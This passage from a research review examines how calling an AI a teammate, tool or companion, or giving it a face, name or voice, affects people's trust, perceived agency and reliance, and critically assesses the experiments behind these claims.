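It's also possible that there are no opposing effects. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign students' opinions of the AI's agency. A student who is enthusiastic about AI may rate it as both cleverer and more useful, without one opinion causing the other. The analysis would then overstate the positive path through agency and, because the total is fixed, overstate the negative direct effect by the same amount. If agency has no effect on usefulness, the label would simply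 make the AI seem slightly less useful. Either way, someone choosing a label will get the same total effect, which did not favour "teammate" on these three ratings.

The label appears to have done better on trust. It had a positive indirect effect on cognitive trust through agency (0.15) and on affective trust through conscious experience (0.13), although the same doubt applies to both effects. Higher trust of this kind may not be desirable. The two groups read about essentially the same AI but differed in their estimates of its ability to plan and act, so at least one group's average estimate was wrong.

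The paper recommends intermediate words such as "support" or "assistant", which might bring some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. This is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment tested it. One compared "support" with "teammate" and the other compared "tool" with "teammate", so neither compared students who read "support" with students who read "tool". The first comparison also didn't establish that "teammate" was worse than "support".

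In both experiments, the researchers also removed many participants for failing attention checks or questions about the story, which left 485 of 876 students in one and 505 of 950 in the other. This makes sense for testing whether the words affect people who read them, but employees who skim an announcement about new software may respond more like the students who were removed. The researchers also say that framing may have its largest effect when people judge an AI from a brief description.

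### Giving a label and holding a view

The remaining study by Harris-Watson and colleagues surveyed 751 people in the United States who used AI at work at least once a week. Each person rated how far they considered one particular AI a tool, a support and a teammate. The more someone saw the AI as a teammate, the more agency and conscious experience they attributed to it, and this link was stronger than the one for "tool" ratings. People who perceived more agency also found the AI more useful and easier to use, and had more cognitive trust in it. Perceived conscious experience was associated with both kinds of trust.

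Nobody had assigned these people a label, so this does not by itself give a manager reason to call the software a teammate. Someone whose AI has caught her mistakes every week for a year may come to see it as a teammate because it is useful. A new employee who is told on her first day that the same AI is her teammate has no such experience with it. Harris-Watson and colleagues therefore distinguish role perception (what people believe) from role presentation (what an organisation tells them), and warn against treating the two as interchangeable.

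*Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026) found that presenting an AI as a teammate does not necessarily lead people to see it as one. In this online study, 217 people imagined a working day in recruitment or science. About 150 of them read that an AI would help them, presented as either a tool or a teammate, and the others read about a human assistant. Those who read about the AI then rated it from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). The average was 27.7 after the tool description and 30.6 after the teammate description, a difference well within chance. Most people in both groups thought of the AI as a tool.

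The researchers then compared people by how they saw the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate felt much more team cohesion with it (a correlation of 0.80) and trusted it more (0.60). The correlation with cohesion is less informative than it seems, because the questionnaires overlap. One item for seeing the AI as a teammate was "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one item for cohesion was "I have a good relationship with the AI". People who agree with one are likely to agree with the other, almost regardless of what the AI does.

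Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that their two stories were too similar and that the teammate story had no emotional side. With only 81 people reading the tool story and 65 the teammate story, the study would also probably have missed an effect as small as the one that "support" and "teammate" had on agency in the experiment with American students. Labels may therefore still change people's views, but the result does show that an organisation can't assume people believe a label. Asking them how they see the system is an easy way to find out. The "AI employee" label in Wiles and colleagues' experiment also seems to have affected only managers who found it credible.

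The words people choose for a machine may also reflect how they see it. In a 2026 experiment, 44 people worked in pairs on a simulated reconnaissance flight, with a software agent as the pilot. The researchers counted how often people spoke of the pilot as a person and how often as an object. Speaking of it as an object was associated with rating it less trustworthy and seeing it as less humanlike, but speaking of it as a person was not related to either. The researchers suggest that people personify machines in speech partly because it makes communication easier.

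A supervisor who hears an operator call the software "she" should therefore not take this as a sign of too much trust. Repeatedly calling it "the thing" may be better evidence that an operator has a poor opinion of it. Over time, the two human crew members came to personify the pilot to a similar degree, and their trust in it also converged, so the way an individual talks about it may partly be a habit of the crew. Neither way of speaking was significantly correlated with team performance, but with only 22 crews, a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, so a weaker link could exist.

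### Messages about AI in general, and a partner in a game

Organisations and journalists also describe AI as a whole, which may affect how people approach any particular system. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three short videos about language models, or no video. The videos presented the models as machines, explaining how they predict the next word; as tools, describing everyday uses; or as companions that might connect with people socially.

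Participants then rated how far language models possess forty mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference was reliable but modest, and both averages were well below the middle of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video, which suggests that people already thought of language models in roughly those terms.

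Nine months later, the researchers showed the videos to 604 new participants and also measured reliance. Participants answered factual questions that had two possible answers, with the help of responses from an invented language model called Theta. Some of Theta's responses were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but the researchers found no overall effect of the videos on how much people relied on Theta. When Theta's responses were inconsistent, however, people who had watched the machine video relied on them less than the other participants did.

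This is one of the few results that connect a message about AI to people's use of flawed answers, and it supports the machine video, not the companion one. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as people being somewhat more vigilant. The video also taught viewers that the model works by predicting likely words, which gave them a reason to be suspicious when it contradicted itself. The word "machine" alone might not have had the same effect. The message that AI is a companion changed beliefs about its mind without making people follow it more, which suggests that warm language does not always lead to overreliance.

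Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, found even less effect from background stories. Their 280 Italian participants read about the history of AI, its technical abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. They then rated imaginary AI systems for insurance, medicine and personal relationships. Trust after either text about AI did not differ significantly from trust after the recipe. The system's use mattered much more, with trust highest in insurance and lowest in relationships. Participants also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them. None of the texts called AI a tool or a teammate, so the experiment tests introductory stories more broadly. It suggests that a general account of AI does little to change trust in a specific product.

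Another kind of experiment gives people a partner whose choices affect their earnings. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one computer-controlled player play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the contributor, so the group earned most if everyone contributed everything, while each player earned most by keeping all their tokens.

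Some groups believed the fourth player was a human and others knew it was an AI. This player, always a computer, either gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. Among the 236 participants in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to contributions, and a further test indicated that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. People mainly responded to the group's contributions in the previous round and continued their own earlier habits. The label also didn't affect whether they cooperated in a one-off game afterwards.

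The 5-token limit calls for caution, partly because the researchers chose it after registering their plan. The three people in each group also influenced one another, so the 236 participants provide less information than 236 people playing separately, and the test may somewhat overstate the certainty of the result. The stakes were tiny as well, as 5 tokens were worth about a third of a penny. Mutzner and colleagues also point out that players saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the fourth player had done. Earlier experiments with pairs consistently found that people cooperate less with an AI than with a person. A label may matter more when people can link it to a particular partner's behaviour, as an operator can when one assistant signs its own drafts.

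The labels in the game were "human" and "AI", not "tool" and "teammate", and sharing money with a partner is different from accepting its advice. The game still shows that a label can lose its influence when people have more useful information.

### Stories and systems, attitudes and behaviour

The experiments are easier to compare when grouped by what participants did and what the researchers measured.

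| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working with a partner or system** | | | |
| Ship-defence game, 60 people | Teammate or tool | Six of ten ratings higher for teammate | Better teamwork behaviour; no significant difference in score |
| Live work with a language model, 778 people | Teammate or tool | More trust in teammate | More positive messages to teammate |
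| Questions answered with Theta, 604 people | Companion, tool, machine or no video | More mental capacities attributed after companion video | Overall reliance unchanged; lower after machine video when answers were inconsistent |
| Public goods game, 236 people | Human or AI | No detectable difference in views of what is appropriate | No detectable difference in contributions |
| **Reading or watching only** | | | |
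| AI newcomer to a team, 505 students | Teammate or tool | More agency and conscious experience; negative direct effects on usefulness, ease and intent | Not measured |
| AI or human newcomer, 485 students | Teammate or support | Slightly more agency for AI, not quite significant | Not measured |
| Imagined working day, about 150 people | Teammate or tool | No detectable change in how people saw the AI | Not measured |
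| Videos about language models, 470 people | Companion, tool, machine or no video | More mental capacities attributed after companion video | Not measured |
| Texts about AI, 280 people | History, abilities or a recipe | No detectable change in trust | Not measured |

A teammate label changed attitudes more readily than behaviour. The behaviour that did change was mostly how people dealt with the partner, such as the tone of their messages. Scores in the ship game and overall use of Theta's answers, the outcomes closest to performance or reliance, did not detectably change. This fits Patton and Wickens's review, which found a low average correlation between trust and dependence.

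Whether participants worked with the AI or only read about it partly explains why "teammate" looks good in some experiments and bad in others. The two live comparisons of "teammate" with "tool" favoured "teammate", and the clearest drawbacks appeared among people who had only read about the AI. Readers have little to judge the AI by except the label and what it might mean for their jobs, while people who have exchanged messages with it for a while can also judge its answers. Harris-Watson and colleagues note that reactions to AI often become less negative or better calibrated as people interact with it more.

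However, the two sets of experiments also used different questions. The gains in the live experiments were mainly in trust and related feelings about the partner, while the negative effects among readers were on usefulness, ease, intent to use and job security. Among the 505 students, the path from the label to trust was also positive. "Teammate" may therefore make a system seem both more trustworthy and less convenient, whether or not people have used it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same people both sets of questions before and after they work with the system.

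The grouping doesn't explain why one story changed students' views and another didn't change readers' views, since both were short texts about an imaginary AI. Differences in sample size and wording are likely reasons. The grouping also doesn't establish how a label affects overreliance. Of the experiments in the table, only the one with Theta reports how people used answers that could be wrong, and it compared messages about language models in general, not names for a particular system.

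## Adding humanlike cues: names, voices, faces and stories

Operators may read a label only once, in an announcement, but they see a face or hear a voice every time they use the aid. Designers might therefore expect humanlike cues to affect trust more than labels do. The "computers as social actors" theory, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the early 1990s, gives some support for this expectation. It holds that people treat computers as social beings, often without noticing, and follow the same social rules with them as with other people.

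On average, though, faces have had small effects. In 2007, Yee and colleagues pooled 25 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without a humanlike face. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) reports that the presence of a face had a correlation of 0.16 with people's opinions of the interface and 0.09 with their performance. A face therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in opinions and less than 1% in performance. Pak and colleagues thought the effect might be larger in particular tasks.

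### A doctor's picture on a health app

In one study, 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83 imagined that they had recently learned they had diabetes. Each person answered 30 questions about managing the disease. A third worked alone, and the rest had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each question and was right on 20 of the 30. Half of the people with the app saw a picture of gears beside its suggestions, and the other half saw a picture of a smiling young female doctor.

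Participants rated their trust in the app from 1 to 7 after every question. The researchers also scored how much people depended on it, giving 4 for accepting a suggestion immediately, 3 for accepting it after looking at the other options, 2 for rejecting it after looking, and 1 for rejecting it immediately. Looking at the other options carried a 30-second penalty.

Students trusted the app with the doctor almost one point more than the app with the gears, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Older adults' trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two designs. But in both age groups, people with the doctor depended on the app more, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Some of the effect sizes printed in the paper are far too large to match its test statistics, so the averages are more reliable. Only 15 people in each age group used each design, so these estimates are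 imprecise. The real difference in the students' trust could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7 points.

A larger trial found no such effect. For *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) recruited 494 people in the United States without professional medical training. Participants read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed to see a professional or could treat himself. A mock symptom-checking app then contradicted every participant's answer, and participants decided again. The app's screen showed a young male doctor, an icon representing AI or an invented company logo.

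| Participants | Measure | Gears or logo | Doctor's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 30 questions | Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.46 | 5.40 |
| | Dependence, 1 to 4 | 2.98 | 3.29 |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 65% |
| Older adults, 30 questions | Trust, 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| | Dependence, 1 to 4 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| | Correct answers | 63% | 66% |
| Online participants, one case | Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 4.50 |
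| | Followed the app | 77.5% | 79.4% |

The AI icon made no difference either, with average trust of 4.50 and 76.4% of people following the advice. Almost everyone (97%) remembered which image they had seen, so they had not overlooked it.

The logo group had 173 people, the doctor group 160 and the AI group 161. These numbers are the same in the abstract, the participant table and the counts of people who followed the advice. One sentence about statistical power swaps the figures for the logo and AI groups, probably by mistake, but this doesn't affect the results.

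The trial found no clear difference in trust between the doctor and the logo, and it was large enough that its data fit poorly with a difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction. The result for behaviour is less precise. The doctor's picture could have lowered the share of people who followed the advice by about 8 percentage points, or raised it by about 9, without the trial detecting it.

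Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Kopka and colleagues suspect that a humanlike design matters only when users can judge how accurate the system is. Pak's participants learned after every question whether their answer was right, while Kopka's made one decision and never found out. Kopka's participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the app's advice. Pak and colleagues had no neutral picture, so the gears may have lowered students' trust as much as the doctor raised it. The difference in the students' trust ratings may also have been partly luck, because the sample was so small. Kopka's larger trial is the better guide for designing an app that people consult once.

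Neither experiment shows that a doctor's picture improves decisions. In the diabetes task, people who saw the doctor were right about 3 percentage points more often than those who saw the gears, not a significant difference. The doctor group would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion, since the app was right 67% of the time. Students who saw the doctor took 27 seconds to answer on average, compared with 43 for students who saw the gears. Pak and colleagues count this as a benefit, although their test of the two designs across both age groups found no significant difference in speed. Students who saw the doctor may have been faster partly because they checked less. The dependence score can't show whether they did, because it combines accepting good suggestions with accepting bad ones.

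Kopka's participants were already easy to persuade, and they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. A panel of experts had judged that the man in the story could treat himself. Of the 307 people who agreed at first, 76% switched when the app wrongly told them that he needed a professional (a relative self-reliance of 24%). Of the 187 who started with the wrong answer, 80% switched when the app corrected them (a relative AI reliance of 80%). Few people resisted the wrong advice, perhaps because seeing a doctor about an itchy foot does no harm. Still, more than half of those who had said they were 100% certain changed their minds. A picture that made people trust this app more would probably not have helped them.

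### Whose face it is

Users may also react to a face's apparent age, sex and ethnicity. The doctor in the diabetes app looked about 25, and Pak and colleagues suggest that this may be why her picture didn't affect the older adults' trust. They also cite a 2010 study of online shopping by Qiu and Benbasat, in which people found a recommendation agent more useful and enjoyable when its apparent ethnicity matched their own, while matching its gender had no effect.

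Pak later worked with McLaughlin and Bass on a survey that used short health stories with pictured agents of different ages and genders. According to the abstract on a Clemson University blog, they asked whether age and gender stereotypes interact with an aid's reliability to affect trust. Kopka and colleagues report that people's trust in an aid with a male doctor varied less with the aid's reliability, and they chose a male doctor for their own app partly for that reason. This makes sense for an experiment that needs a stable picture, but it would be a drawback in a real product, because trust should fall when an aid is less reliable.

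### A car with a name and a voice

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice delivering the script, adapted where necessary.

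After a six-minute drive, people rated Iris's mental abilities 0.65 standard deviations higher than those of the unnamed self-driving car. They also reported slightly more trust in Iris, but the difference (about 0.3 standard deviations) was not statistically significant. On the next drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be unavoidable. People in Iris stayed calmer than those in the unnamed car, by 0.68 standard deviations on a measure that combined the change in their heart rate with how startled they looked on video. When the researchers averaged everything they had counted as trust, Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher.

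The paper's title says that anthropomorphism "increases trust", but most of the evidence for this comes from how calmly people reacted to the crash, which is different from relying on the car. People in the unnamed self-driving car reported far more trust in their vehicle than people who drove themselves, but they were no calmer, so calmness and reported trust evidently measure different things. A human voice might also soothe people without changing their opinion of the car's driving. The researchers measured how long people looked away from the simulator, which would be a sign of poor monitoring, but people in both self-driving cars did so less than 3% of the time, leaving little room for a difference to appear.

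Waytz and colleagues explain the effect through mind perception. They argue that a car that seems able to think and feel also seems more competent, and their statistical analysis is consistent with that. However, their four questions about the car's mind covered its intelligence, awareness of its surroundings, foresight and route planning. Someone who just thought the car drove well could rate it highly on all four. The analysis may therefore show only that people who think a car is competent also trust it.

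The experiment introduced the name, gender and voice together, so it's unclear which of them mattered, the same problem as with ALEX-3. There is more direct evidence that the kind of voice matters. In a 2001 study by Nass and Lee, which Pak and colleagues describe, people liked a synthetic voice more and found it more credible when its apparent personality matched their own.

### Life stories, and robots as colleagues

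A designer can also leave a machine unchanged and tell people a story about it. In *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, Onnasch and Roesler (2019) had participants read either a humanlike or a functional description of NAO, a humanoid robot, before working with it on a cooperative task. Afterwards, participants could donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning.

People who had read the humanlike description were less willing to donate, which surprised the researchers. In a follow-up study, they also told participants how the robot was useful for the task, and the difference disappeared. The story didn't make the robot seem more humanlike in either study, perhaps because NAO already has a face and a body. The studies also didn't measure reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to follow the robot's advice. Still, the experiments suggest that a humanlike story can distract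 people from what a machine is for, and that stating its function can prevent this.

Factory robots are a harder test of teammate framing, because workers may see a new "colleague" as taking their job rather than helping with it. In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) asked factory workers with no experience of cobots (industrial robots that can work next to people without a protective barrier) to read a description of one online and rate their trust before and after. The descriptions varied how humanlike the robot sounded and also addressed its relationship to the worker.

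The humanlike description raised trust only among workers who saw the relationship as cooperative. Kopp and colleagues think this is because people react differently to the prospect of losing their job to a human than to a machine. Their data can't fully establish that, because the result depends on how each worker perceived the relationship, and a worker who already liked the idea of robots might see one as both more cooperative and more trustworthy. Giving workers any information about the cobot also seemed to raise trust, which Kopp and colleagues suggest may come from imagining contact with it.

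Kopp tested the idea again with a real robot in his dissertation, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing* (2022). Students met a cobot in a laboratory, and this time the description had no significant effect on how they perceived it. Information about the robot didn't raise their trust either, but working with it raised their trust considerably. The students and the factory workers also had different attitudes to robots and different knowledge of them, so it is unclear whether real contact weakened the description's effect or whether students were harder to influence.

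*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), by another group of researchers, reported a similar pattern. How a robot was introduced and its social behaviour, such as speech and gestures, both affected whether people saw it as having a mind, but only in virtual encounters and not in real ones. As with labels, a story may matter most when people have little else to go on, although the live "teammate" experiments are a partial exception.

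In interviews and surveys before his experiments, Kopp also found that employees trusted cobots to be physically safe but worried about how they would change their routines. Fear of losing one's job was widespread and could undermine trust in a cobot. Trust also depended on the people who developed, programmed and introduced the cobot. Employees called humanlike features irrelevant, but the way they talked about the robots suggested that they humanised them anyway. If a manager names a cobot Charlie without explaining what will happen to the jobs on the line, workers still lack the information they care about most.

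### Conversation and the word "I"

Chatbots are a newer case, and most of them give humanlike cues by conversing in ordinary language and referring to themselves as "I". Bonny and Wynne, in *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as ...*, showed people simulated conversations between a user and an AI in a smartphone app. The more conversations people saw, the more likely they were to rate the AI as a humanlike teammate. People who had a less negative attitude to robots or were generally more trusting were also more likely to do so. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike tended to find it more trustworthy, useful and acceptable.

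Bonny and Wynne conclude that experience with natural conversation can make people see AI more as a teammate and improve the results of working with it. Their study supports the first claim well, but the second needs evidence about results, and participants only rated an AI that they watched someone else use. Conversations also show how good an AI's answers are, so participants may have trusted the AI because of what it told the user rather than because it seemed human.

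To isolate the effect of the pronoun, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. For example, one version of an invoice checker could report "I found two errors" and another could report "Two errors found", with the same two errors in both cases. They could also plant a third error that the checker misses and count how many people notice it. Bonny and Wynne varied the amount of conversation, which is a much larger change than a pronoun.

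Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Parasuraman and Miller in which people trusted a decision aid more, and performed better, when it was polite. The polite aid was patient and did not interrupt, unlike the impolite one. But interruptions also disrupt whatever the user is doing, so some of the performance gain may have come from better timing rather than from the aid seeming courteous.

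### Matching the cue to the task

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published a meta-analysis of research on humanlike robots in *Science Robotics* in 2021. They searched more than 4,800 articles and used 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in total. According to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool* (2021), a statement on the results, humanlike features had a positive effect overall on how people perceived, felt about and behaved towards robots. But the researchers found no evidence that these features made robots seem safer or improved performance on joint tasks, so people may find a robot more intelligent and likeable without working any better with it.

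Most of the earlier positive findings came from social robots in settings such as care and education, where getting along with the robot is part of the purpose. Roesler says in the statement that in industrial settings a humanlike design can "disguise the utilitarian character of robots" and so reduce trust. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, found some support for this in a survey of 228 people, who read scenarios about factory and care robots. In factories, respondents trusted technical-looking robots more than humanlike ones. They were also more willing to work with a robot in a factory than in care.

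The same mismatch can occur with software. Kopka and colleagues describe an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people trusted a humanlike interface less than a technical one while the system was highly reliable, though the comparison changed as reliability fell. They also cite Hertz and Wiese, who found that people prefer help from whichever agent they think is most expert at the task. For example, people may expect a doctor to know more about symptoms and a computer to be better at arithmetic. A friendly face might therefore add nothing to a payroll system, or even make it seem less competent.

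This suggests a distinction between cues that imply competence and cues that only make a system seem warm. The results for Iris fit it. People liked Iris no more than the unnamed self-driving car, but they thought it smarter and better at anticipating events, and they trusted it more on some measures. However, the doctor's picture on the symptom checker strongly implied medical competence, yet it changed neither trust nor behaviour. A cue may need to imply competence to raise trust in advice, but that isn't always enough. None of these experiments varied warmth and competence separately, for instance by showing the same app with a smiling doctor, a stern doctor or a smiling passer-by.

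Cues that hint at competence are also usually misleading. The doctor's picture did not make the diabetes app more accurate, and the voice did not improve the car's driving. If such a cue works, it gives people a reason to trust the system that is unrelated to its performance. Pak and colleagues sensibly recommend humanlike designs only where people underuse reasonably reliable aids. A designer would first have to show that users are rejecting good advice, and the 78% of people who followed the symptom checker clearly were not.

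According to the meta-analysis, humanlike features are more promising when they serve the task, such as eyes that move to signal what a robot is processing. A worker who sees the robot look at the wrong part can stop it before it picks the part up. This feature goes beyond framing because it shows the operator what the machine is doing. Eyes painted on the casing would look just as human but wouldn't provide this information. Similarly, a software assistant that highlights the invoice line it is reading gives a reviewer something to check, whether or not the assistant has a name.

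## Humanlike and machinelike aids after a mistake

Giving an aid a name or a face may affect trust more after the aid has made a mistake than before. An operator who catches an error has to decide how much to keep trusting the aid, and its presentation could affect how harshly she judges it. Human factors researchers have long suspected that people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. If so, making an aid seem more human might protect people's trust in it, whether or not it still deserves that trust.

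### The expectation of perfection

Madhavan and Wiegmann argued in 2007 that people bring different schemas, or sets of expectations, to humans and to automation. People expect humans to be fallible, so they excuse a human's error fairly easily. They expect machines to be close to perfect, so a machine's visible error surprises them and reduces their trust more than a human's would. For example, a finance manager who finds that a colleague has added up a column wrongly may assume the colleague was tired. If a spreadsheet makes the same mistake, she may doubt every total in the file.

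Her reaction to the spreadsheet isn't unreasonable. Ordinary software that gets a sum wrong will get it wrong again under the same conditions, while a tired colleague will probably recover overnight. This reasoning applies less well to a language model because its output can vary even when the input is the same, so one wrong answer is weaker evidence that the next will be wrong.

Much of the early evidence came from Dzindolet and colleagues. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) draws on Dzindolet and colleagues' 2002 work to explain that people start by assuming a machine makes no errors, and trust it too little once they see that it does. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises several of Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. Participants who had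 never used a particular aid tended to consider it trustworthy, and overrelied on it when it was worse than their own judgement. Those who had worked with the aid tended to underuse it, even when it performed better than they did. The underuse disappeared when the researchers gave people continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, even without revealing the aid's individual decisions.

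The feedback result suggests that people underused the aid because they misjudged whether they or the aid performed better. Someone who notices the aid's errors but not her own can easily conclude that the aid performs worse. A running score for both corrects that impression without changing the aid's appearance. Office workers rarely get such a score, because nobody grades their drafts or the software's.

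Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that the kind of mistake also matters, because failures on tasks that operators find easy undermine trust in an aid. People may reasonably doubt that a machine that fails at an easy task can do a harder one. This inference goes wrong when the machine's weaknesses differ from a person's. An operator might then abandon a system because it failed at something easy, and lose its help with the difficult part of the job.

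### Trust resilience

In the three experiments of *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues tested whether human likeness protects trust. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The researchers wanted to know whether people apply the same social norms to computers as to other people.

De Visser and colleagues found that more humanlike agents had greater "trust resilience", which they define as a higher resistance to breakdowns in trust, especially when there was more uncertainty. The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust. Designers may therefore not need to make an agent look human to slow the loss of trust, if a plain program that tries to repair trust does nearly as well.

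Trust resilience is about how well trust holds up as advice gets worse. It doesn't measure whether the remaining trust matches the quality of the advice. Suppose that an operator is right 75% of the time on her own and has just caught her aid in an error. Over the next 100 decisions, she follows the aid 60 times if it seems machinelike and 80 times if it seems humanlike. Otherwise she uses her own judgement, and she can't tell in advance which advice is good. (These numbers are invented.) Her results depend on what the error meant:

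| What the error meant | Aid's accuracy now | Right decisions, machinelike aid | Right decisions, humanlike aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare slip | 95% | 87 | 91 |
| The aid has got worse | 50% | 60 | 55 |

Suppose a user has 100 decisions to make after an aid makes a mistake. She loses trust in a humanlike aid more slowly, so she follows it on 80 of them, but follows a machinelike aid on only 60. She decides the rest herself and is right 75% of the time. If the mistake was a rare slip and the aid is still 95% accurate, she gets 87 decisions right with the machinelike aid (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.75) and 91 with the humanlike one (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.75). If the aid's accuracy has fallen to 50%, she gets 60 and 55 right. The difference is always 20 × (the aid's accuracy − her own), so losing trust more slowly helps her when the aid is more accurate than she is and harms her when it is less accurate.

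When she catches the error, she doesn't know whether it is a slip or a sign of a real decline. In this example, she gains 4 decisions with the humanlike aid after a slip and loses 5 after a real decline, so it is the better choice only if the chance that a visible error signals a real decline is below 4 in 9, or about 44%. That chance is probably much lower for a mature product with a long record. It may be higher for a system that its supplier has just updated, or one that has started to receive an unfamiliar kind of document.

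In the experiments by de Visser and colleagues, the advice did get worse, so people who kept trusting it were slower to respond to a real change. Resilience could still have helped them if trust in the computer fell below what its advice deserved, as the theory about expecting perfection predicts. To tell whether it did, researchers would need to compare trust with actual reliability at each stage of the decline. The effect of uncertainty is a concern either way, because operators who can't check advice themselves are also the least able to notice that it has got worse.

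A later replication did not find the same protection. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. Participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, judged how much they trusted it, and then made a final decision. The four agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

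Every participant worked with all four agents, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But by their third or fourth agent, participants may have learned to expect its advice to get worse, whatever the agent looked like. By the end of the experiment the advice was always wrong and resilient trust would have been harmful, so the lack of resilience is good for calibration.

### Whether machines start ahead

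According to the theory about expecting perfection, machines lose more trust after a mistake because people expected more of them. Whether people do seems to depend on the task and the kind of trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) review evidence that people initially expect more of machines, but they also cite studies in which people overestimated the human's reliability instead, or in which initial trust did not differ.

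Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine being in a five-person team organising an author's book tour. When the team's data analyst moved to another project, Dawn took over. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a human for the other 68. Both groups read nearly the same portfolio for Dawn, with the same award and praise from colleagues.

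On five-point scales, people rated the AI lower than the human on trustworthiness (3.75 against 4.02) and on affective trust, the sense that a colleague cares (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust was almost the same (4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human). When the AI and the human had identical credentials, people considered the AI about as competent as the human but not more so, which doesn't fit a general expectation that machines are perfect.

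The two groups also did not differ in what Georganta and Ulfert call trust behaviours, but these were very different from reliance. Participants chose between options such as having a supervisor distribute the tasks or having the team decide together. Someone could favour collective decisions and still check every figure Dawn produced. Dawn did no work in the study, so participants never saw it make a mistake.

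Other experiments did find higher initial trust in AI. In a study by Maehigashi and colleagues, participants either did mental arithmetic or named the emotions in photographs of faces. Before giving their own answer, they saw one from a partner introduced as an AI, a human or a social robot with a humanlike body. Before the arithmetic began, people trusted the AI more than the human. The researchers report no such difference before the emotion task.

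*Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, a summary of research at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two studies in which people solved chess puzzles or designed trusses (frameworks of connected bars, as in a bridge) with an AI teammate. The researchers told some participants that the teammate was human. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI than when they were told it was human.

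Higher acceptance did not improve results in those studies, possibly because people accepted more bad suggestions along with the good ones, as in the earlier hypothetical comparison of two labels. Joint performance depended on how well the teammate performed, and the teammate's supposed identity had no significant effect. The summary cautions against deceiving people about whether they are working with an AI.

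In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report an experiment in which participants had a financial incentive and their decisions could affect other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This overreliance often led to poor outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

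These experiments suggest that AI has an advantage when people see the work as suited to a machine, such as arithmetic or chess. This advantage may extend further, since Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately used a task that belonged to no particular field. AI seems to start level with humans or behind them when people judge whether a colleague cares about the team. Georganta and Ulfert mainly asked for opinions, while the chess and advice experiments recorded what people did with an answer. People may well feel less warmly towards an AI but follow it more.

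### How far trust falls

Maehigashi and colleagues also measured how trust changed when the partner made mistakes. The partner answered the first 12 problems correctly, the next 12 wrongly and the last 12 correctly, and participants rated their trust after every four problems. The analysis covers 156 people, 26 for each combination of partner and task.

The researchers measured the fall in trust as the difference between the last rating before the errors began and the first one after, which followed four wrong answers in a row. They report a lower difference for the AI than for the human, but they don't state which rating they subtracted from which. A drop from 5 to 3 could be recorded as −2 or +2, so a lower difference could mean a larger or a smaller fall in trust.

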